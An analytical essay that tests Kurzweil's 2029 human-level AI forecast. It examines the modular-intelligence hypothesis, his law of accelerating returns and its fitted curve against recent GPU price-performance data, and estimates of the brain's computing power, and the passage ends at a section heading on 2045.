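# Kurzweil's extrapolation from computing power to human-level AI, and the idea that general intelligence is many narrow intelligences combined

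## The two claims and the terms they use

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who did early work on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis and later became a researcher at Google. He expects artificial intelligence to reach the human level by 2029. He also expects "the Singularity" around 2045, meaning a period when people merge with machines far more capable than themselves and technology changes too fast for an unaided human to follow. He gave the 2029 date in a 1999 book and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). For much of that time, his colleagues expected human-level AI much later than he did. In the Wired interview *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalls a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College where the consensus was that it would take fifty years and he estimated 23.

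The 2029 date rests on two claims. The first is an extrapolation from the falling price of computing to a machine with the processing power of a brain. The second, called the modular-intelligence hypothesis here, is that a general mind consists of many specialised abilities working together. If that is true, engineers might reach a general machine by building the abilities separately and joining them. The two claims are logically independent.

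### Narrow AI and general intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take their account of narrow AI from Kurzweil's 2005 book. A narrow system performs one specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so at least as well as people do. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. They point out that no chess program can find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car's software cannot submit a legal chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its camera. "Narrow" therefore describes the range of a system's abilities and implies nothing about their quality.

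General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it in nearly these words. They argue that generality comes in degrees, because even a very simple system reaches some goals in some situations, and no finite system reaches every goal in every situation. People, for example, do badly in the deep sea or inside a star. Generality also varies along a great many dimensions. To say that one system is more general than another, someone has to list the possible tasks and decide how much each should count, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no way to do this that is not arbitrary.

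If they are right, a narrow system that grows broader crosses no natural line into generality, so anyone forecasting a date for human-level AI has to choose where to draw one. Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, on any subject, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil takes a valid pass to mean that the machine has mastered language and common-sense reasoning as humans have.

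Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with general intelligence at about the human level, but "general" and "human-level" are different properties. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that apes presumably have some general intelligence but are nowhere near human level at spelling. The Turing test mostly measures how closely a machine resembles a human, so a very general machine could in principle fail it. Kurzweil observes that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away.

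### The argument in four premises

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double every few days. Seven doublings before they cover the whole lake, the pads cover only 1/128 of it, less than one per cent, and the owner sees no cause for alarm. Exponential growth also means that a large error in the target changes the forecast date relatively little. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten years, so a target a thousand times higher than expected would be reached only about ten years later.

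Kurzweil spreads his case over several chapters and several books. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Computing power per dollar of hardware, or price-performance, grows exponentially.
2. The processing power of a human brain is a finite figure, and cheap hardware will reach it on a date that anyone can work out from the growth rate.
3. The software that would make such hardware intelligent arrives at about the same time.
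4. It arrives because engineers broaden narrow programs and combine them.

Therefore human-level AI comes by 2029.

Kurzweil bases premise 1 on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For premise 2, he estimates the brain's computing power in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the 2005 book. His figure is 10^16 calculations per second (cps), which he considers enough to reproduce what each brain region does without copying every cell. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

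The first two premises establish only that fast computers will be inexpensive. Kurzweil says explicitly that computing capacity enables intelligence but is not its sole determinant. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, notes that his 2005 calculation is based on hardware, but that elsewhere he agrees human-level intelligence also needs substantial progress in software. His timetable lists the two separately. It predicts hardware equal to the brain in supercomputers by about 2010 and in personal computers by about 2020, effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer that passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In the Wired interview he adds that software improves exponentially too. If so, premise 3 would be a second extrapolation of the same kind as premise 1. But it is much less obvious how to measure progress in software than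 in hardware, which has a natural unit in calculations per second per dollar.

The scaling-only view is a stronger claim than Kurzweil's because it drops premise 3 as a separate step. It holds that researchers already have general methods that work and need only more computing power to reach AGI. Kurzweil did not hold this view, at least in 2005, though his many graphs of hardware prices make it easy to think he did.

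### Where the fourth premise comes from

Premise 4 is older than the 2029 date. TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050* revisits a 1991 interview in which Kurzweil said the AI systems of the day could diagnose a limited range of illnesses, play a game like chess, make one type of financial decision, or guide a missile to a building. He said these systems "become idiots again" outside their own field. He proposed widening the machine's expertise by combining different systems, including speech recognition.

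In a 2002 reply to the business magazine *Red Herring*, Kurzweil denied that "strong AI", his name for machine intelligence at or above the human level, was a separate endeavour from existing work on narrow AI. This is perhaps the plainest form of the claim. On this view, narrow AI research, carried far enough, leads to strong AI without a second research programme.

Kurzweil makes the same point twice in the 2005 book. Early on, he writes that applications that were once narrow are gradually broadening in one activity after another, such as reading electrocardiograms, landing aeroplanes, controlling automated weapons and making credit decisions. He adds that the performance of these systems increasingly depends on integrating several types of AI. Much later, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he attributes the trend to engineers refining existing methods, developing new algorithms,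 and combining several methods into intricate architectures. As a result, he writes, "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow", and systems will have several ways of approaching each problem, as people do.

The early examples support less than he concludes from them. If one program reads electrocardiograms and another lands aeroplanes, adding a third that grants loans increases the number of automated tasks but doesn't make any single system broader. Good evidence for premise 4 would be a system that did one thing well and came to do several, ideally with its skill at the old task helping with the new ones. The remark about integration points in that direction, but integrating several methods can also just produce a system that is better at landing aeroplanes.

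Kurzweil brings the modular view of the mind into his extrapolation in a single sentence of the appendix. There he builds a simple model in which the power of computers depends on the world's knowledge of how to build them. The model requires this knowledge to be cumulative, so that new methods add to the old ones. His example of incremental accumulation is the human brain, which he says evolutionary psychologists consider "a massively modular intelligence system" that evolved bit by bit. A module here is a part of a mind specialised for one kind of problem.

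The equations that follow require knowledge to accumulate, but they would still hold if the brain were a single uniform learning device. The comparison with the brain matters much more for premise 4. If evolution produced general intelligence by adding one specialised part after another, then accumulating specialised programs over a long period looks like a method that has already produced general intelligence once.

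Kurzweil reports that evolutionary psychologists argue for a massively modular brain, but theories of the mind differ greatly on this. Even if the psychologists are right, each new module evolved in an animal that already had the others and had to survive with all of them, so a module that worked badly with the rest was a handicap from the start. A chess program and a speech recogniser from two different companies have never been under that pressure to work together. A modular brain would therefore show that general intelligence can consist of specialised parts, but not that parts built separately for unrelated purposes will add up to it.

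The 2029 date does not depend on premise 4 alone. In 2005 Kurzweil also expected software to come from studying the brain. He reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades. If narrow skills do not add up to general intelligence, software copied from the brain could in principle still arrive by 2029. Conversely, the modular-intelligence hypothesis could be true and the date still wrong, for example because the price of computing stopped falling or because joining the parts took fifty years.

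### Three ways to scale a narrow system

People who argue about whether "scaling narrow systems" leads to AGI may mean enlarging one narrow program, collecting many of them, or training a single network on many tasks. An objection that rules out one of these approaches may not apply to another.

Enlargement means giving a program more computing power without changing its task. Kurzweil's example is again chess. Kasparov scorned chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later. Kurzweil credits the yearly doubling of computer power, which multiplies it by 32 over five years. Figures in his later book provide a more extreme example. The General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1959, looked for proofs by trying out combinations of axioms. With ten possible axioms at each step and twenty steps to a solution, there are 10^20 combinations.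 Kurzweil gives the speed of a computer of that year as about 100,000 operations per second. Even at one combination per operation, the full search would have taken some 32 million years. At the speed he gives for a Google cloud machine in 2023, 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, it takes about four seconds. No other kind of progress in AI produces gains that large. The program's task is still the same, though, and it can only work on problems that somebody has written out in formal logic.

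Collection means putting many narrow programs side by side. This is the natural reading of Kurzweil's 1991 remarks, and O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* rejects it as a project. If a car has one bot that discusses where to go, a second that recommends restaurants and a third that plays chess with a bored passenger, it just has three separate bots. On this view, adding more would never produce a general intelligence, because generality depends on how abilities are integrated, not on how many there are. Kurzweil would probably agree that integration matters, since he too speaks of integrating and combining. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can achieve it by joining existing programs.

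Kurzweil himself gives a reason for doubt, though he applies it to rules within a single program. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, diagnosed infectious diseases with hand-written if-then rules, and in 1979 evaluators found it at least as good as any of the doctors they compared it with. But programs of this type stayed narrow. A set of n rules has 2^n − 1 possible combinations, which is 31 for five rules, 1,023 for ten, and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Even if only a tiny fraction of the combinations cause trouble, eventually a new rule that fixes one fault creates more than one other. Kurzweil calls this the complexity ceiling. The count is the same for any parts that can affect each other, so a collection of programs could also reach the ceiling unless its designers keep most of the parts from interacting.

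The ceiling is one of Kurzweil's reasons for preferring neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from the strengths of many simple connections. Training adjusts these strengths using examples, so nobody has to write the rules. This lets one network learn many tasks together, which is called joint training. By 2024, joint training had become his main evidence. He describes GPT-4 and Gemini, large language models from OpenAI and Google, as broadening their abilities to many different domains, and calls this "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence".

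GPT-4 is good evidence that AI systems have become broader, as Kurzweil said in 2005 they would. It is weaker evidence for the route he described, because its abilities came from training one network rather than from joining a finished translator, essay-writer and programmer. A defender of the modular-intelligence hypothesis can reply that specialised parts may form inside such a network as it learns. The general system would then still be a combination of narrow abilities, though not one that engineers put together. Researchers can find out whether this happens only by examining the inside of these networks. Deep Blue's inability to do anything but play chess has no bearing on the question, because it concerns the enlargement of a single narrow system.

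## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the price of computing

Kurzweil's first premise is that computing power per dollar grows exponentially. The best-known evidence for this is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) asks what causes this trend and whether it will continue after transistors stop shrinking. His answer is the law of accelerating returns, which holds that computing improves even faster than exponentially.

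### From computer design to exponential growth

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* builds the law from three quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Two assumptions connect them, with c1 and c2 as constants:

V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·V

The first assumption is that computing power, V, rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil calls this conservative because inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better type of circuit and a better processor layout each multiply V by some factor. The second assumption adds the feedback, since engineers use existing computers to design new ones and learn faster when the existing ones are faster.

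Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Anything that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially, so W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t), where W0 is the initial knowledge. Knowledge doubles every ln 2/(c1·c2) years, and so does computing power.

The doubling time in this model is constant, but in Kurzweil's data it is not. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To account for the speed-up he adds a fourth quantity, N, the resources that the world spends on computation. He assumes that N grows exponentially, N = c3·e^(c4·t), and that learning depends on spending as well as on computing power:

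dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

The solution is W = W0·exp((c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)), where W0 is now just a constant. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

In this second version, knowledge grows at a percentage rate of c1·c2·N, which is proportional to spending. If spending stopped rising, growth would return to an ordinary exponential. So the feedback from better tools produces exponential growth, but all of the acceleration beyond that comes from growing budgets, which the model assumes. The model also has no term for the people who design the computers.

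### How much depends on one exponent

Both versions take it for granted that new knowledge arrives in proportion to the knowledge that already exists. Suppose instead that dW/dt = W^a, where the exponent a measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. At a = 1 this is the exponential again. For any other value the solution, starting from W = 1, is

W = (1 + (1 − a)·t)^(1/(1 − a))

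For a below 1 this is polynomial growth. With a = 0.5, for example, W eventually grows as the square of time. For a above 1 the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(a − 1), and W becomes infinite at that moment. Small differences in a are nearly invisible at first and enormous later:

| Time | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

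In the appendix, Kurzweil considers exponents above 1 but doesn't discuss exponents below 1. He rejects those above 1 because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he says the trends so far match a double exponential. He then derives the double exponential a second way, from dW/dt = W + W·ln W, where the logarithm represents a network effect. He argues that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, so the total value of a network with n users grows roughly as n·log n. This derivation doesn't require rising budgets. Kurzweil therefore has two mechanisms for the same curve, and his main reason for preferring either of them to the alternatives is that the curve fits the trends so far.

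In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested a common assumption in economics, that the growth rate of a technology is proportional to the number of people researching it. Kurzweil's second version has the same structure, with spending in place of researchers. The paper found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, while density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, it should have become more than 18 times as fast.

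Their figures imply a rough value for a. If dW/dt = c·S·W^a, where S is the number of researchers and chip density stands in for W, then the growth rate per researcher is c·W^(a − 1). Bloom and colleagues estimate that this rate fell by about 6.8 per cent a year while density rose by 35 per cent, so a − 1 is about −6.8/35 and a is about 0.81. This value already includes any help the researchers got from better computers, and it assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. If they partly duplicate each other's work, a is somewhat closer to 1 but still below it. With a fixed number of researchers, an exponent of 0.81 would make density grow as roughly the fifth power of time, but Moore's law stayed exponential because the industry kept adding researchers.

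Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that nobody should have expected constant effort to produce exponential growth. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. An eighteenfold increase in researchers looks small by that standard. This is a fair point in Kurzweil's favour, because if existing knowledge gave no help at all (a = 0), the industry would have needed 32 million times as many researchers. The returns he describes do exist, but they seem too weak to sustain exponential growth on a fixed budget.

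Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the diagnosis. They find that firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but that firm growth has declined after controlling for patent growth. Kurzweil's forecast of computing prices depends on actual improvements rather than patents, so it matters little whether ideas or growth has become harder to find.

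If machines did the research themselves, research effort would rise with V, the exponent would become about 1.81, and growth would be explosive. But this would require computers able to replace chip designers, so it better describes what might follow human-level AI than how the world would get there.

### The fitted curve and its dates

Kurzweil doesn't estimate the constants of his model one by one. He fits a curve of the double exponential form directly to the twentieth-century machines:

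calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the inner power is 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, which is 2.5 billion calculations per second. Between those two years the height above −11 has multiplied by 3.4, and the formula continues at the same pace per century. Worked out for other years, it gives:

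| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 10.5 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil's three hardware dates come from these figures. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10^16, his figure for one brain, in 2023. One cent, a hundred-thousandth of that price, would buy the same amount in 2037, and $1,000 would buy 10^26, the total for ten billion brains, in 2049.

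Unlike the 2005 appendix, which has the same curve, the 2001 essay notes that the figures from 2000 onwards assume "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations that a network performs at each of its connections. Kurzweil expected these to cost at most a hundredth as much as an ordinary processor's calculations, particularly on partly analogue hardware, and he equated the saving to about six years of progress. The formula has no jump at 2000, even though the meaning of a calculation changes there. Dividing the later figures by 100 converts them to ordinary calculations, and $1,000 then buys a brain's worth around 2029.

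The fit is also hard to reconcile with the explanation from spending. In that version of the model the growth rate is proportional to N, and the growth rate of the fitted curve rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, so N should have grown by only a factor of 3.4 between 1900 and 2000. In 2005 Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Dividing that by 3.4 implies that the world of 1900 spent nearly $300 billion a year on mechanical calculators and census tabulators, but it obviously spent far less. Budgets must have grown enormously while the growth rate rose only a little, which is the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found in chips. The network-effect version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on budgets.

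### What a dollar bought by 2025

A modern comparison depends on the precision of the calculations, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process, and neural networks still work well with them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing Epoch's figures by 16 or 8 gives an approximate speed at 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch estimates what buyers paid.

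The table applies this to three chips at 2025 prices: Nvidia's older H100, its newer GB300, and the TPU v6e that Google designed for its own data centres. Kurzweil's curve gives 5.0 × 10^16 for 2025.

| Chip | Per $1,000 at 16 bits | Per $1,000 at 8 bits | Kurzweil's figure divided by the 8-bit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.8 × 10^13 | 7.7 × 10^13 | about 650 |
| GB300 | 8.9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^14 | about 280 |
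| TPU v6e | 2.3 × 10^14 | 4.5 × 10^14 | about 110 |

At 4 bits the GB300 would reach about 3.6 × 10^14, still 140 times below the curve. The TPU does better partly because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, with no profit for Google, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. The curve passed the GB300's 8-bit figure in 2017, so on this measure the chip was about eight years behind the curve.

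The comparison is generous to Kurzweil in other ways. He plotted whole machines, whereas Epoch's prices cover only the chip and its card. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. Peak speed is also a theoretical maximum, and memory has not kept up with it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory took more than three years to double.

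The GB300 and the TPU should be compared with Kurzweil's full curve, which they fall short of by a factor in the hundreds. He allowed a factor of 100 for switching from general-purpose processors to hardware built for neural networks, but these chips are already built that way, and their price reflects the saving. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre chips have contained special units for multiplying grids of numbers, the main operation in such networks. Dividing Kurzweil's 2025 figure by 100 would lower it to 5 × 10^14, within a factor of three of the GB300 at 8 bits and almost level with the TPU, but it would count the same saving twice.

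The pace is also slower than that of Kurzweil's curve. Epoch AI weighted each chip by its share of spending and found that performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Nearly all of the rise came after the middle of 2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation. Three years is a short period, but the rate is similar over a longer one. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 chip of 2016, which also implies a doubling about every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's curve rises by a factor of more than 700 over the same nine years.

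Other measurements show even slower progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.07 years for those used for machine learning. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that release prices doubled every five years, which together with their 16-bit trend implies that performance per dollar doubled about every two years. They also explain that some popular figures are much higher because they mix levels of precision. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Gains from reducing precision can't continue for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

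If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second at 8 bits about ten years after the end of 2025. Epoch's range of growth rates gives eight to thirteen years. Kurzweil predicted 2023, but the mid-2030s now looks more likely. The delay weakens his forecast for personal computers more than his forecast for AI, because 10^16 calculations per second already costs only about $56,000 in GB300 chips, and companies that train large models spend billions of dollars on such chips.

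### S-curves and successive technologies

An old objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that everything that grows eventually stops. Many processes follow an S-curve, in which a quantity grows slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off towards a ceiling. In the standard version the growth rate is r·(1 − y/K), where y is the current level, K the ceiling and r the initial rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90 per cent of r, although the level can double only a little more than three times before reaching the ceiling. Data from the early part of an S-curve therefore look exponential and contain almost no information about where the ceiling is. Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves for forecasting, has argued on these grounds that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of such a curve for an exponential.

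In *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, Bess says that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven more, and so on. Intervals that halve each time add up to a finite total (14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28), so progress would become infinite within a generation. This pattern corresponds to an exponent above 1, which Kurzweil rules out. Under a double exponential, the doubling times shrink more and more slowly, and growth is finite at every date. The objection is therefore stronger against some of Kurzweil's looser descriptions of progress than against the curve he fitted.

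Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one flattens, so the sequence as a whole stays exponential. He counts five technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law is the S-curve of the fifth, and in 2001 Kurzweil predicted that it would end by 2019 and that a sixth technology, three-dimensional circuits, would then continue the exponential growth. Critics compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food. Kurzweil answers that technology's resources are its own growing stock of tools and human ingenuity, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it this century.

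Four successful changeovers are some evidence that a fifth will succeed, but little evidence that it will come on time. Overall growth in computing power stays exponential only if each new technology is ready before the old one levels off and has a limit many times higher. Growth is doubly exponential only if each technology also improves faster than the last. Kurzweil's argument from ingenuity gives a reason to expect new technologies, but not at the intervals this growth requires.

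It is hard to judge whether events since 2001 fit Kurzweil's prediction. Performance per dollar did keep growing, as he predicted, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the raw speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has grown faster than Moore's law. They trace much of this growth to specialisation, including shorter numbers and the special multiplying units, and call it a workable route "at least temporarily". In the best years of Moore's law, processors became faster without higher prices or greater energy use, whereas recent gains have generally brought both. Calling specialised chips the sixth technology is questionable because they are still integrated circuits. If anything that keeps performance rising can be counted as a new technology afterwards, no record of progress could show that the changeover had failed.

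### Statistical tests of technology trends

Kurzweil chose his 49 machines because they were famous, and that choice could have affected the shape of his graph. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed an independent collection of six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting technologies of each period. In all six series, they could reject a constant exponential rate and the doubling times had shrunk, so the acceleration Kurzweil found was not an effect of his choice of machines.

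They also tested his double exponential against two alternatives. One is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The other is two ordinary exponentials joined at a break around the Second World War, as the economist William Nordhaus had proposed for computing speed. On a standard score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, the double exponential came third, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. All three run close together through the historical data and diverge widely after it.

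This divergence is the main difficulty for a forecast. The same points would also fit a single acceleration in the middle of the twentieth century followed by a constant growth rate, which would give quite different values after 2000. But the continuing acceleration in Kurzweil's curve explains only a small part of the miss, because growth since 2005 has been slower than the rate he had already measured. Had the curve kept its 2005 growth rate, it would have reached about 10^16 in 2025, one fifth of the value it actually gives and still more than fifty times the GB300's 8-bit figure.

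A good fit to the past is a weaker test than a forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies. For each year in the record, they estimated the rate of improvement from the previous five annual changes and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

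Farmer and Lafond's model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. Each year's change is the average improvement plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate because a technology that falls behind has no tendency to return to its old trend line. In the simplest version, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes used for the estimate. The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ²/m term, which dominates at long range, comes from error in the estimated average rate. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, the observed errors grew much as the model predicts.

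The results support extrapolation in general, since trends were consistent enough to be useful and breaks in them were too rare to ruin the forecasts. Technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more, and computer hardware is among the fastest. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, there are signs, based on less data, that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

For a twenty-year forecast made in 2005, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of a factor of six in either direction, with about 95 per cent of outcomes within a factor of 37. This calculation uses 37 past changes and their estimate of the volatility of transistor prices, which are not the same thing as computing power per dollar, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the GB300's shortfall of a factor of 280 at 8 bits is well outside the range. A single curve with single dates also does not show that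 even an error of a factor of ten would have been unremarkable.

Exponential trends do not extend to technology as a whole, although the 2001 essay claims that its law does. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of coal has no long-term trend over 150 years, and the price of American nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than 2,000. Of the 66 technologies in the data, 13 showed no significant improvement, and Farmer and Lafond left these out of their tests. The success rate therefore applies to technologies already known to be improving, which clearly include computing.

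The improvement may depend on cumulative production rather than calendar time. Under Wright's law, the main rival to Moore's, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. When production grows exponentially, this also makes cost fall exponentially over time, so the two laws are hard to tell apart. An earlier comparison by Nagy and others found that they fit past data equally well, which an outside researcher quoted in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* called surprising. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws also tend to err in the same direction and by similar amounts. If demand for chips weakens, the price of computing keeps falling on schedule under Moore's law but falls more slowly under Wright's, which would delay the dates Kurzweil projects.

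## A brain's worth of computing and the software to use it

To predict when $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing, Kurzweil needed a growth rate for computing power per dollar and an estimate of how many calculations per second (cps) a brain performs. Nobody can measure the brain's speed in cps directly, because a brain doesn't execute instructions. Estimates run from about 10^14 to 10^21 cps, a ten-million-fold range.

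### Counting the brain's calculations

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplies three round numbers: 10^11 neurons, an average of 10^3 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second in each connection.

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 cps

He counts connections because he thinks most of the brain's calculation happens there. A connection passes a signal from one neuron to another with a certain strength, and he treats each signal as one calculation. He calls the total "conservatively high". The main reason to agree is his rate of 200 calculations per second, since most neurons fire far less often than that on average. But other choices make the total lower. Some estimates of the number of connections are ten times higher, and counting one calculation per signal leaves out whatever else a neuron does with its inputs.

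In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that simulating every neuron would take 10^19 cps, compared with 10^16 for reproducing the brain's function region by region. His estimate for neurons is higher because a detailed model of the processing in a neuron's branches takes about a thousand calculations per signal.

The lower figure assumes that engineers can find shortcuts. Kurzweil's example is Lloyd Watts, who turned studies of the auditory system into software that locates and identifies sounds in real time. According to the 2001 essay, simulations like this need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons they simulate could theoretically perform.

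In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his whole estimate on a comparison of this kind. He chose the retina, which mainly detects edges and motion and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a million detections, ten times a second, take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The method relies on working programs rather than on guesses about how much computation a signal represents, but it assumes that the programs do everything the retina does and that the rest of the brain is no harder to imitate for its size.

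Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compared several estimation methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Using average firing rates, he estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through the brain's connections each second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Physics also sets a rough ceiling, because the brain runs on about 20 watts and erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

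The table shows when $1,000 buys each amount of computing. One column uses Kurzweil's curve. The other starts from the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025 and applies growth of 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured.

| Estimate | cps | On Kurzweil's curve | At 49 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 2017 | already passed |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2020 | 2030 |
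| Kurzweil 2005, function of each region | 10^16 | 2023 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 2024 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil 2005, every neuron | 10^19 | 2032 | 2053 |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10^21 | 2037 | 2065 |

The effect of an error in the brain figure on the date depends on the growth rate. If price-performance multiplies by g every year, a brain figure that is 1,000 times too low delays the date by log 1,000 / log g years. On Kurzweil's curve, g is about 2.2 in 2026, so the delay is about nine years. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil says price-performance doubles every sixteen months, which makes the delay thirteen years. At Epoch's growth rate of 49 per cent a year, the delay is seventeen years, and at the slow end of Epoch's range, where g is 1.35, it is 23 years, or about a generation.

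When growth is slow, an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by more years, whether earlier or later. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 is right, $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing around 2030 even at 49 per cent growth a year, only seven years after Kurzweil's date.

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists, and training one costs more. In *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge, Kurzweil expects a human-level machine to get a twenty-year education in "a few weeks or a few days". Doing it in three weeks would be about 350 times faster than a person learns. If the machine had to do everything a brain does in those twenty years, it would need about 7 × 10^18 cps while it was learning. At 2025 prices that is some $39 million of GB300 chips, which a large company could easily afford but a household couldn't. As Kurzweil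 points out, other machines can copy what the first one learned, so the training cost arises only once.

### The calculation behind 2045

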